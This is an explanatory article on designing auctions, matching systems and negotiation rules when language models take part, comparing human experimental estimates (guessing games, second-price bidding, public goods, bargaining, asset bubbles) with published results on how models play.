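# Mechanism design for people and language models together: which estimates from human-only experiments fail

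## What designers take from experiments with people

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for auctions, matching systems, markets and negotiations. A set of such rules, called a mechanism, turns participants' actions, such as bids or rankings, into an outcome and any payments. Designers don't control those actions, so they have to forecast them. Part of the forecast comes from theory, and much of the rest comes from laboratory experiments in which economists record how people play under a given set of rules and pay them according to how well they do.

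Nearly all of those experiments had only human players. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now also bid, rank and bargain. A *model participant* is a language model that chooses actions in a mechanism, for itself or on behalf of a person. A *human-only estimate* is a number or regularity about behaviour from an experiment in which all players were people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) warn designers that such estimates may fail once model participants join. Whether an estimate fails depends on what it measures and how the designer uses it.

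### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids for one object, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It is also called a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Suppose bidders have *private values*, meaning each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to anyone else.

A bidder who values the object at $20 can do no better than bid $20, because the winner pays the highest rival bid and the bidder's own bid affects only whether they win. If the highest rival bid is $15, bids of $20 and $30 both win and leave a gain of $5. If the highest rival bid is $23, a bid of $20 loses the auction and costs nothing, while a bid of $25 wins and leaves a loss of $3. If the highest rival bid is $18, a bid of $17 loses the auction and forgoes the $2 gain that a bid of $20 would have secured.

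A *dominant strategy* is an action that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting one's true value or preferences is a dominant strategy. Such mechanisms are attractive in practice because bidders don't need to predict what others will do. According to the economist Kagel, Vickrey designed his auction specifically to remove this strategic uncertainty.

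Most mechanisms lack this property. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so bidders who bid their full value gain nothing even if they win, and everyone has to decide how far below their value to bid. Theorists usually answer this with an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only their own. With five bidders who are neutral towards risk, and values that are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, each bids four-fifths of their value in equilibrium, so the $20 bidder bids $16. But this is good advice only if the rivals bid roughly as the equilibrium requires. A bidder who is sure that no rival will go above $12 has no reason to bid $16. In equilibrium everyone's expectations about the others are correct, and Rubbini (2023), in *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations*, calls this assumption particularly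 unpalatable where people face an interaction for the first time, as participants in a new mechanism usually do.

### The two-thirds guessing game

The "p-beauty contest" is a standard tool in economics for measuring what people expect of one another. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average of all the numbers wins a prize, which is split if players tie. The p in the name is the fraction, here two-thirds.

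The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. If anyone chooses a positive number, two-thirds of the average must be lower than the highest number chosen, so the player who chose it could improve their chances by going lower. If everyone is at zero, a player who moves up alone ends up further from the target than the rest and loses their share of the prize. Elimination leads to the same result. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and no higher number makes sense. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6 and on toward zero.

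Few people follow the chain to its end. *Level-k reasoning* is a model of how they stop short. A level-0 player does not think strategically and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response, two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and chooses about 22. Level 3 gives about 15, and level k gives 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches zero but never arrives. (The exact best response is slightly lower, because a player's own number pulls down the average. In a large group the difference is small.)

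In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people. In the two-thirds version, which 67 people played, the average first guess was 36.73 and nobody chose zero. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who guessed the equilibrium, zero, would have lost. Almost half the first guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 numbers, and at most a tenth were at level 3 or beyond. Guesses fell over four rounds, but Nagel found no sign that most people were reasoning more deeply. They mostly applied about two steps of reasoning to the previous round's average, which kept falling.

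With more than two players, the game has no dominant strategy. The best number to choose depends on what a player believes about the others, so a change in those beliefs directly affects the choice. This makes the game useful for detecting changes in beliefs, but probably a poor guide to how much behaviour would change in a strategy-proof auction.

### What designers use the estimates for

Depth of reasoning, which the guessing game measures, matters wherever people must anticipate one another. In *Behaviorally Optimal Auction Design*, Crawford, Kugler and colleagues (2009) calculated how it affects the best reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. In one of their examples, two bidders in a first-price auction have values between 1 and 10, with low values more common than high ones. If the bidders play the equilibrium, the best reserve is 1, which excludes nobody. If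 both are level-1 players who imagine a rival bidding at random between the reserve and 10, each bids halfway between the reserve and their own value. Raising the reserve then raises every remaining bid by half the increase, and the best reserve rises to about 1.33.

The best choice of format can change too. In the same family of examples, a first-price auction with a suitable reserve earns more from level-k bidders than the best second-price auction does, because level-k bidders bid their values in a second-price auction. Crawford and colleagues also caution that the levels may change when the design does, since a new rule can alter what people take to be the naive way to play. This caution applies well beyond their examples.

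Even when bidders have a dominant strategy, designers want to know the size and direction of their errors. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, ran second-price auctions with values drawn between $0 and $28.30. With five bidders, 67.2% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27.0% were within five cents of it and 5.7% were below. Bidders keep overbidding because they seldom lose money by doing so. A winner lost money about a quarter of the time, and the chance of a loss over all bids was about 5%.

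A seller choosing between auction formats needs to know how people bid in each, and *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists several regularities. People overbid in second-price auctions, so a seller who forecasts revenue by assuming truthful bids will guess too low. In first-price auctions, they shade their bids too little. They suffer the winner's curse when the object has the same uncertain value to everyone, because the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. Under the second-price rule, they bid more truthfully when a clock raises the price and bidders drop out than when they submit sealed bids. Theorists connect this difference with a stronger form of strategy-proofness called obvious strategy-proofness.

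In matching systems the corresponding number is the rate of truthful reporting. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, had 432 students rank seven imaginary schools, paying from $16 for a place at the best one down to $2 for the worst. They compared three mechanisms:

- The Boston mechanism fills places for good in each round, first choices first. A student who aims too high may find their second choice already full, so misreporting can pay. Only 14% to 28% ranked truthfully, depending on how the experimenters set the payoffs.
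- The Gale–Shapley mechanism, also called deferred acceptance, keeps every place provisional. A school holds its highest-priority applicants so far and drops one if a higher-priority applicant turns up later. Trying for a favourite costs nothing, the mechanism is strategy-proof for students, and 56% to 72% were truthful.
- Top trading cycles, in which students in effect swap the places where they have priority, is also strategy-proof. The rate was 43% to 50%.

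Designers use these rates to estimate how much of a strategy-proof mechanism's theoretical benefit will remain with real users, and to judge how far to trust the data that a running system produces. Under the Boston mechanism, for example, 70.8% of the students got the school they had listed first, but only 28.5% got the one they liked best.

An early version of that experiment helped change how Boston assigned children to schools. In October 2003, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues presented the laboratory evidence to the city's school planners, alongside theory and the history of similar schemes (*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, 2006). The staff accepted that families might be gaming the system but wanted proof from Boston's own records. Those records showed patterns consistent with strategic ranking by some families. They also showed that many children who got none of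 their listed schools could have got one with a different ranking. This local evidence settled the question, and in July 2005 the School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance.

For negotiations, designers usually estimate people's fairness thresholds, meaning the smallest share each person will accept. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and another accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse small ones. A designer who knows how thresholds are distributed can predict how often talks will break down and choose suggested splits or minimum offers accordingly.

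For some purposes, designers need to know how much overbids vary between people as well as their average. Suppose that in a second-price auction Ann values an object at $20 and Ben values it at $19. If both overbid by $1, Ann still wins and the object goes to the person who values it more. If Ann bids her value and Ben overbids by $2, Ben wins, pays $20 and loses a dollar, although the average overbid is the same. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions*, a re-analysis of Kagel and Levin's data, reports that efficiency rose over time while overbidding stayed as frequent, and attributes this to the overbids becoming more alike.

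Independence of errors is the assumption designers are least likely to write down. Chen and Sönmez ran each session as a single round with no feedback and treated each person's ranking as an independent observation, which let them recombine rankings from different sessions to estimate efficiency. Designers who hope that mistakes will average out in a large market rely on the same assumption. If each of n participants makes an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]. With 100 participants and no correlation, the typical error in the average is a tenth of one person's. With a correlation of 0.2, it is almost half, and adding participants barely reduces it. Copies of one language model working from similar instructions may well make correlated errors.

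### Two ways for an average to move

Once models take part, a human-only estimate can go wrong because the models play differently from people, or because people play differently in their company. A little accounting keeps the two apart. Let h0 be the average action of people in an all-human group. Replace a share s of them with model participants, and let mL be the models' average action and hs the average of the people who remain. The new overall average is s·mL + (1 − s)·hs. Subtracting h0 gives the change:

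**s(mL − h0) + (1 − s)(hs − h0)**

The first term, the *composition effect*, is the change from replacing some people with models. The second, the *response effect*, is the change in how the remaining people play once models take part.

An example with invented numbers for the guessing game shows why the split matters. People average 36 when they play among themselves, and models then make up a quarter of the group. If the models guess 12 and the people drop to 30, the composition effect is 0.25 × (−24) = −6 and the response effect is 0.75 × (−6) = −4.5, so the average falls from 36 to 25.5. If the models instead guess 52 and the people still drop to 30, the composition effect is +4 and the response effect is still −4.5, so the average falls only to 35.5. A designer who watched only the average would conclude that the old estimate still held, even though it no longer described the people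 and didn't describe the models either.

The formula also works for rates, such as the share of truthful rankings or of refused offers. It does not cover outcomes that depend on particular individuals. For example, the price in a second-price auction is the second-highest bid, so two high-bidding models in a group of ten can set the price while the average bid hardly changes. The variance also needs its own calculation, because mixing two groups with different averages adds s(1 − s)(mL − hs)² to it, even if everyone within each group acts identically.

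Human-only data identify only h0. In an all-human session s is zero, so both effects are zero by construction, and the results provide no information about mL or about hs in a mixed group. Running more such sessions, or larger ones, only makes the estimate of h0 more precise. Letting models play among themselves gives a first estimate of mL, though they may act differently against people. Estimating hs requires people who face models, or who at least believe they do.

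Where beliefs matter, hs is likely to differ from h0, because h0 already depends on who the other people are. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the response effect should in theory be zero, because the best action is the same whoever the others are. But when Kagel and Levin moved bidders between groups of five and groups of ten in a second-price auction, which is strategy-proof, bids were about three cents lower per dollar of value in the larger groups.

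## Checking estimates of reasoning, cooperation and trading against how models play

To forecast the composition effect, a designer needs to know how models play the games that produced the human-only estimates. Researchers have now run many of those games with models. In most runs, the models played against copies of themselves, simple programs, or opponents that were only described in the prompt (the written instructions a model receives), so the results are only first estimates. They also go out of date quickly. The newest models below, such as OpenAI's GPT 5.1, came out in late 2025, and several results come from GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

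### Depth of reasoning

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) took 16 versions of the guessing game from published experiments with people. They gave each version 50 times to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompt stated the rules, described the opponents in a few words, such as "undergraduate students", and asked for a number and a reason. It offered no prize, and each game lasted one round.

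In Nagel's two-thirds version, where people averaged 36.73, the five models' averages ran from 2.80 (about level 7) to 22.24 (level 2). If models made up a quarter of a group, the composition effect would be about −3.6 with the highest-guessing model and −8.5 with the lowest. All five models guessed lower than people on average, but a designer can't usefully estimate the size of the effect without knowing which model will take part.

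A lower guess also isn't necessarily better. A model that guessed 22 against Nagel's students would have come close to the winning number, while one that guessed 3 would have lost to most of them.

The gap depends heavily on the size of the model. Alekseenko and colleagues ran the same game on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The smallest model's average guess was 53.00, the 8-billion model's was 42.50, the 70-billion model's was 34.08 and the largest model's was 17.66. The small models guessed higher than people, and the 70-billion model was close to the human average. This may explain the opposite result in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, which reports that model agents playing one another reasoned at levels 0 to 1, shallower than people.

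The wording of the prompt also affects how models play. When the researchers replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in Nagel's game rose to 33.52, close to the human figure. When they recast the game as a television contest in which players put stones into a pot, Llama 4 Maverick answered zero every time. These changes mostly preserved the ranking of the models but altered the numbers a designer would use in a forecast.

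All five models guessed lower when the prompt described cleverer opponents. In a 24-player version, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.46 against opponents described as scoring high on a test of reflective thinking and 23.10 against those described as scoring low. The prompt also told the model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so the experiment can't distinguish strategic adjustment to weaker opponents from imitation of a less reflective person.

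With only two players, zero is a dominant strategy because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so the lower number wins. People often miss this. In an earlier experiment that Alekseenko and colleagues cite, 10% of undergraduates and 37% of an audience of decision researchers chose zero. None of the models' 500 explanations across the two-player versions identified the dominant strategy. Some models still guessed close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, averaged 1.04 against the conference audience under the reworded prompt. These low guesses rest on the assumption that opponents are clever, so they don't show that a model will play a dominant strategy when its reasoning assumes foolish opponents.

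Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied depth of reasoning by testing a single family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, across 360 combinations of settings. These included model size, the prompt's tone and "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Guesses in the two-thirds game mostly fell as size rose from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model, with 32 billion, answered 44.44 at every temperature. That number is the highest possible target after two steps of eliminating impossible guesses, so it appears in textbook treatments of the game, but it is a poor guess. Teo takes such results as a sign that the models retrieve a stock answer for a familiar type of game instead of working one out, which seems plausible for the largest model.

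Designers would most like to know how models guess against people. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests this with records of people playing the guessing game on the MobLab platform. A model has to choose its number in response to the human play, so the benchmark would penalise a model that moves towards the equilibrium too early.

### Keeping track of opponents

In a repeated mechanism, such as a weekly procurement auction, participants can also learn one another's habits. The best evidence comes from rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, each player picks one of the three moves at random with equal probability, which leaves no pattern for an attentive opponent to exploit.

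Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used an existing dataset in which 411 people each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven bots followed a simple rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's last move. The other eight looked for patterns in their opponent's play and countered them. Wang and colleagues then had four models play the same bots for the same payoffs: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller model that OpenAI released openly. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices.

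The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mostly because they learned faster. People who kept playing reached similar win rates against the rule-following bots. Against the two hardest pattern-seeking bots, people did worse than random play would have, while the three models did slightly better. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the game went on, perhaps because it handled the lengthening record badly.

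To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly revises short computer programs. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the history of the game. AlphaEvolve kept programs that were simple and predicted well on games they had not been fitted to. For people and for each model, the researchers then picked the simplest program whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best.

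All of the chosen programs learn which moves have scored well and forecast the opponent's next move, but they forecast it in different ways. The program for people keeps a running tally of how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the Gemini models keep a separate tally for each previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table. If a bot nearly always goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, a single tally is useless for prediction because each move appears about a third of the time, while separate tallies for each previous move predict the next one almost every time.

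These programs predict play well, but Wang and colleagues do not claim that people or models think this way. The program for people also describes an average and would probably not fit an expert. Still, the result fits the win rates, and it clarifies what makes a player "deeper". None of the programs accounts for an opponent who is modelling the player in return. In level-k terms, people and models are all at level 1, and the strong models just keep better records. A designer who corrects only for depth of reasoning would miss this advantage.

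The models' advantage over people also emerged recently, within about two generations of models. Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2024 study of ten-round games in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 still did worse than people.

### Cooperation

Early experiments suggested that models were unusually cooperative. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. The clearest number comes from Brookins and DeBacker (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single-round game, against 37% for people.

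This has not held up for models in general. In another study on Teo's list, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people over 100 rounds, and Llama 3 cooperated less. Teo's study of Qwen cites two 2025 papers, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less to public goods than other models did. It also cites a benchmark by Affonso (2026) of 25 models in 38 games, in which cooperation rates varied 48-fold between models. A contribution scheme based on GPT-3.5's level of cooperation would probably collect less than expected from that model's successors.

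Two kinds of training may have opposite effects on how much models contribute. Instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised initial contributions and had the largest effect on them of any setting that Teo varied. Training in reasoning seems to push models towards the self-interested answer. If so, the net effect would depend on the model, and a developer could change it with an update unrelated to the mechanism.

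In the same experiment, Teo found that the models' contributions changed differently over time from people's. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it earns the group 1.6 tokens and costs its contributor 0.6. In the human data, from 96 people in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among the Qwen models they rose slightly, with an average rise of between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round at each model size. The steepest fall under any combination of settings was 0.63 tokens a round, which Teo regards as a quirk of one small model.

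Teo concludes that the models pick a level of play and hold it, without updating their beliefs as the game goes on. Part of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 32-billion-parameter model did respond to other players. When Teo told it what the others contributed on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token, about as much as people do. A player that responds this way will still contribute steadily in a group of near-copies, because nobody gives it a reason to change. Human groups include some people who contribute less than the rest, and the others then lower their own contributions. The same model's contributions might therefore decline in a group with people, even though they did not among near-copies.

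A second test gives stronger evidence of static play. Teo told the models which round was the last, when they had no future cooperation left to protect. People usually contribute somewhat less in that round, but the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing as before at all but one temperature. In Affonso's benchmark, however, larger models did defect in the last round, and *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that its agents moved towards equilibrium over repeated rounds much as people do. Static play therefore looks more like a property of Qwen 2.5 at these sizes than of language models in general.

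### Bargaining

Designers of negotiation rules care about how much of the possible gain the parties realise and how they divide it. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured both in a three-player trading game. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If one player values blue at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both can gain by trading blue chips for green. Players take turns to propose a swap until each has made three proposals.

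The researchers recruited 216 people online and paid them according to their gains. They then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built program that updated its estimates of the others' values after every response. In the version with three colours, people realised 59% of the largest possible gain and GPT-4o 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro realised 42% to 45% across the versions. The purpose-built program did best, at 74% to 80%.

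GPT-4o's total was similar to people's, but its offers were quite different. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave, while the language models often gave more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one. The models also proposed more trades that would leave them worse off than people did, and other models accepted most of these offers. They tended to commit chips early and then lack them when a better trade came up.

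In this experiment, people bargained only with people and copies of a model only with each other, so whatever one copy conceded went to another and the total barely changed. If a person replaced one of the three copies, the person would presumably gain part of what the models conceded, at the expense of whoever the models represent. A human-only estimate of total gains might therefore remain accurate when models like GPT-4o take part, while an estimate of how those gains are divided could be badly wrong.

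Fairness thresholds also seem to differ between people and models. Teo's review finds that models in ultimatum games generally make more equal offers than people and refuse fewer unfair ones. One study on the list, by Kitadai and colleagues (2024), finds that models with stronger reasoning come closer to the theoretical solution of tiny offers and no refusals. A minimum offer set to keep people from walking away would then do little to prevent breakdowns among models, though it would still protect them from poor deals. Qian and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but neither could reliably propose valid trades, so their study can't show whether the concessions persist in these newer models.

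### Trading

Laboratory markets are known for bubbles, in which people pay far more for an asset than it will ever return. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran a standard market of this kind with six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-2, Mistral Large, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran three markets for each model, with 20 copies of it trading in each, and 19 markets with people for comparison.

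Traders have 30 rounds to buy and sell shares that each pay 0.4 or 1.0 in cash per round with equal probability. Cash earns 5% interest per round, and at the end every share converts to 14 units of cash. A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 units of cash earn 0.70 a round in interest and a share earns the same on average. Traders should pay more than 14 only if they expect to resell at a higher price.

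People expected that, or behaved as if they did. The mean squared distance between the average human price and the true value of 14 was 429.80, a typical gap of about 21 units. The figure was 0.54 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for GPT-4o, so their prices stayed within about a unit of the true value. The other models did worse, but the highest figure among them, for GPT-3.5, was only 26.37.

Some of the markets nonetheless resembled human ones. Prices among copies of Grok-2 rose and then crashed, and those among copies of Mistral Large did the same on a smaller scale. Among copies of GPT-3.5, prices climbed and never came down. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 for a time, which the human markets never did to that extent. The researchers also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Two stayed near 14, and the third had a clear bubble with a lower peak than human markets reach.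 Models that price an asset sensibly among copies of themselves can still take part in a bubble when they trade with different models.

Several features of the design made sensible pricing easy. The share's value never changed, traders could find it with one division, and the instructions gave an example in which a share with a market price of 20 still paid out only 14. People received matching instructions but had 20 seconds to enter orders, whereas the models could write notes to themselves between rounds. A market in which traders have to estimate a changing value would be a harder test and closer to the markets that designers build. Until someone has run that test with current models, a designer shouldn't assume that adding models to a market will calm it.

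### How much models vary

Most of the evidence suggests that copies of one model behave more alike than people do. Henning and colleagues found less variety in trading strategies among models than among people. In Teo's public goods game, the relative spread of contributions was 0.109 for a single configuration of Qwen and 0.200 for people. Raising the temperature didn't fix this, because it only added variation around one kind of play. Pooling different configurations raised the spread to 0.179.

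A tournament in late 2025 shows the bunching in more detail. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the Colonel Blotto game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. In the largest round, 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 models all played one another. Among the models, 84.8% of the numbers assigned to states ended in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 61.4% among people. More than a quarter of the model strategies split the trips nearly equally, at about 11 per state, compared with 6.8% of the human strategies.

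People took all of the top ten places, but the strongest models of the time still outscored the average person. Each match is worth one point in total, so the model scores that Dagaev and colleagues report imply that people averaged about 238. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268. Weaker models pulled down the models' overall average.

Model participants may not all act alike, because both the models and the people instructing them differ. In the guessing game, Alekseenko and colleagues could tell two models' averages apart in 82% of comparisons. Qian and colleagues cite an experimental marketplace, studied by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. Outcomes varied more there than when people negotiated directly. The variation a designer should expect depends on how many different models take part and on whether users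 write their own instructions or keep the defaults.

### Do models lack the human error term?

Designers' work would be simpler if they could use theory for the models and keep the laboratory estimates for the people, and Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* comes close to supporting this. Teo writes a person's decision as a fully rational player's answer plus an error term, δ, caused by limited computation. Teo argues that δ is roughly zero for a model in well-known games, because the solutions are in textbooks and papers, and a model trained on them can retrieve the answer without doing the calculation that people get wrong. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects models to make errors, but of a different kind from people's.

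Some of the results fit the argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o priced the asset almost perfectly, and some models choose numbers close to zero in the guessing game. The concessions in Qian and colleagues' chip game don't count against the argument, because that game was new.

Other results are hard to reconcile with it. The two-player guessing game has a published solution, but no model explained it. Economists have analysed Colonel Blotto for a century, yet most of the models still chose convenient numbers. Textbooks give the equilibrium for rock-paper-scissors, but the fitted programs for both Gemini models include a tendency to repeat the previous move, a bias that people share. Teo's own experiment with Qwen is perhaps the hardest to reconcile, because the models kept contributing through all ten rounds of the public goods game, although contributing nothing is the dominant strategy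 in each round.

Teo could reply that the paper allows level-k play as the rational baseline where equilibrium is implausible, but that makes the claim hard to test, because almost any guess is rational for some level. The weaker claim that models' errors often differ in size and shape from people's still holds. This is much less convenient for design, because neither the equilibrium nor the human-only estimate can replace measuring the models that will take part.

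### The estimates side by side

The values for models below belong to the versions named and should not serve as constants for language models in general.

| Estimate | People | Models | Direction of the gap | Stable across model generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first guess, two-thirds game | 36.73 | 2.80 to 22.24 (five models, 2024–25) | Models lower | Only among larger models; small ones guess as high as people or higher |
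| Forecasting an opponent in repeated rock-paper-scissors | Tally of past moves | Tally that depends on previous moves (Gemini 2.5, GPT 5.1) | Models more precise | No; GPT-4 did worse than people |
| Cooperation, single-round prisoner's dilemma | 37% | 65% (GPT-3.5) | Models higher | No; reasoning models contribute less in related games |
| Change in public goods contributions per round | −0.91 tokens | +0.13 to +0.24 tokens (Qwen 2.5) | People decline, models don't | Doubtful; larger models defect in the last round |
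| Share of possible gains realised in bargaining, three colours | 59% | 62% (GPT-4o) | About equal | Unknown |
| Chips offered per chip requested | About 1 | Often more than 1, up to 5 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Models concede more | Unknown |
| Mean squared distance of price from true value | 429.80 | 0.54 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 26.37 (GPT-3.5) | Models closer | Yes for the six models tested, none newer than 2024 |
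| Relative spread of public goods contributions | 0.200 | 0.109 (one configuration of Qwen 2.5) | Models narrower | Unknown; mixing configurations narrows the gap |
| Colonel Blotto numbers ending in 0, 1 or 2 | 61.4% | 84.8% (26 models, to late 2025) | Models more bunched | Unknown |

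## Checking estimates of bidding in auctions

Auction designers rely on estimates from human-only experiments because they can't work out from theory how far people overbid or which format people find hardest. In the September 2026 version of their study, Shah and colleagues checked such estimates against five language models in seven auction settings. They were testing whether models can stand in for people in experiments, but the results also show how well these estimates describe model participants.

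Three of the models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from August 2024 to February 2025 and bid without reasoning at length first. GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, reasons at length before bidding, and Llama-3-8B is a small model that Meta released openly. The bidders in each auction were three copies of one model, each told to maximise expected profit, so no model bid against a person or a different model.

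### Putting people and models on one scale

Most published experiments report averages and frequencies, not individual bids, so Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids. They assumed that some people bid close to what theory recommends, some above it and some below. They then chose proportions and sizes that fitted the published figures and used these to simulate bids. For an experiment by Li (2017), for example, they put half the bids near the bidder's value, 40% above it and 10% below, with an average bid of 1.08 times value.

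They then measured error with the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD. Let b be a bid and t the bid that theory recommends to that bidder, which is their value in a second-price auction and the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction. Then:

**SMAD = 100 × (average of |b − t|) ÷ (average of t)**

Suppose two bidders in second-price auctions value the object at $20 and $30 and bid $18 and $33. Their bids differ from their values by $2.50 on average, and their values average $25, so the SMAD is 10%. The measure treats an underbid and an overbid of the same size alike.

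Two of the seven settings use independent private values, as Kagel and Levin's experiments did. Three use *affiliated* private values, in which each bidder's value is a shared amount plus a personal one, so a high value suggests that rivals have high values too. Of these, one is a sealed second-price auction and two are clock auctions, one that announces when a rival drops out and one that doesn't. The last two have a common value, meaning the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. The table gives the SMAD in percent, with a dash where a model had eight or fewer usable bids.

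| Setting | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock with hidden exits, affiliated values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
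| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Clock with announced exits, affiliated values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |

### The size of errors

The size of people's errors poorly predicts the size of the models' errors. Shah and colleagues repeated their reconstruction of people's errors 2,000 times with slightly different inputs to allow for gaps in the published figures, which gave a range for each private-value setting. Across the five settings, the errors of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell inside the human range twice, and those of GPT-4o once. GPT-5-mini's errors were below the range in all five settings, and Llama-3-8B's were above it.

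A match with human bidding in one auction format is also weak evidence of a match in another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error was almost the same as the human error in first-price auctions but nearly double in second-price auctions. Error also depends on settings unrelated to the auction, such as temperature. GPT-4o's second-price error was 8.7% at the usual temperature and 14.8% at the lowest one tested.

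The estimate of people's first-price error, 24.8%, seems less certain than its range suggests. One part of the appendix attributes the error to people bidding almost their full value instead of the equilibrium bid, although bidding full value in a first-price auction earns them nothing. But the fitted parameters elsewhere in the appendix place three-quarters of the same bids near the equilibrium. If the parameters are more accurate than that explanation, the error is probably smaller than 24.8%.

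Some of a model's measured error may come from how the experimenter collects its bid. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti and Hoseini (2026) gave six small reasoning models the estimated chance of winning at each possible bid and compared their choices with an exact calculator's. When the researchers asked for the answer before the model had closed its reasoning, the weakest model captured 42% of the calculator's advantage over a model that did not reason. When the reasoning was closed first, that share rose to 84%. GPT-5-mini's clock bids are missing for a similar reason. It stated the dominant strategy without going through the procedure price by price, so there were no bids to record.

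### The direction of errors

A designer who uses human data to predict language models' bidding errors can get their direction wrong as well as their size. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92% of the human bids that missed the bidder's value were too high. Among bids more than 2% away from value, 81% of GPT-4o's were too low, as were 94% of Llama-3-8B's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly overbid, doing so about two-thirds of the time, but it underbid like the other models when values were affiliated.

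Comparing average errors can mislead because it ignores their direction. In the affiliated-value auction, people's average error was 9.3% and GPT-4o's was 10.7%, but 80% of the human errors were overbids and 92% of GPT-4o's were underbids. A seller who applied the human estimate to copies of GPT-4o would forecast a price above the second-highest value, but the copies would usually pay less than that value.

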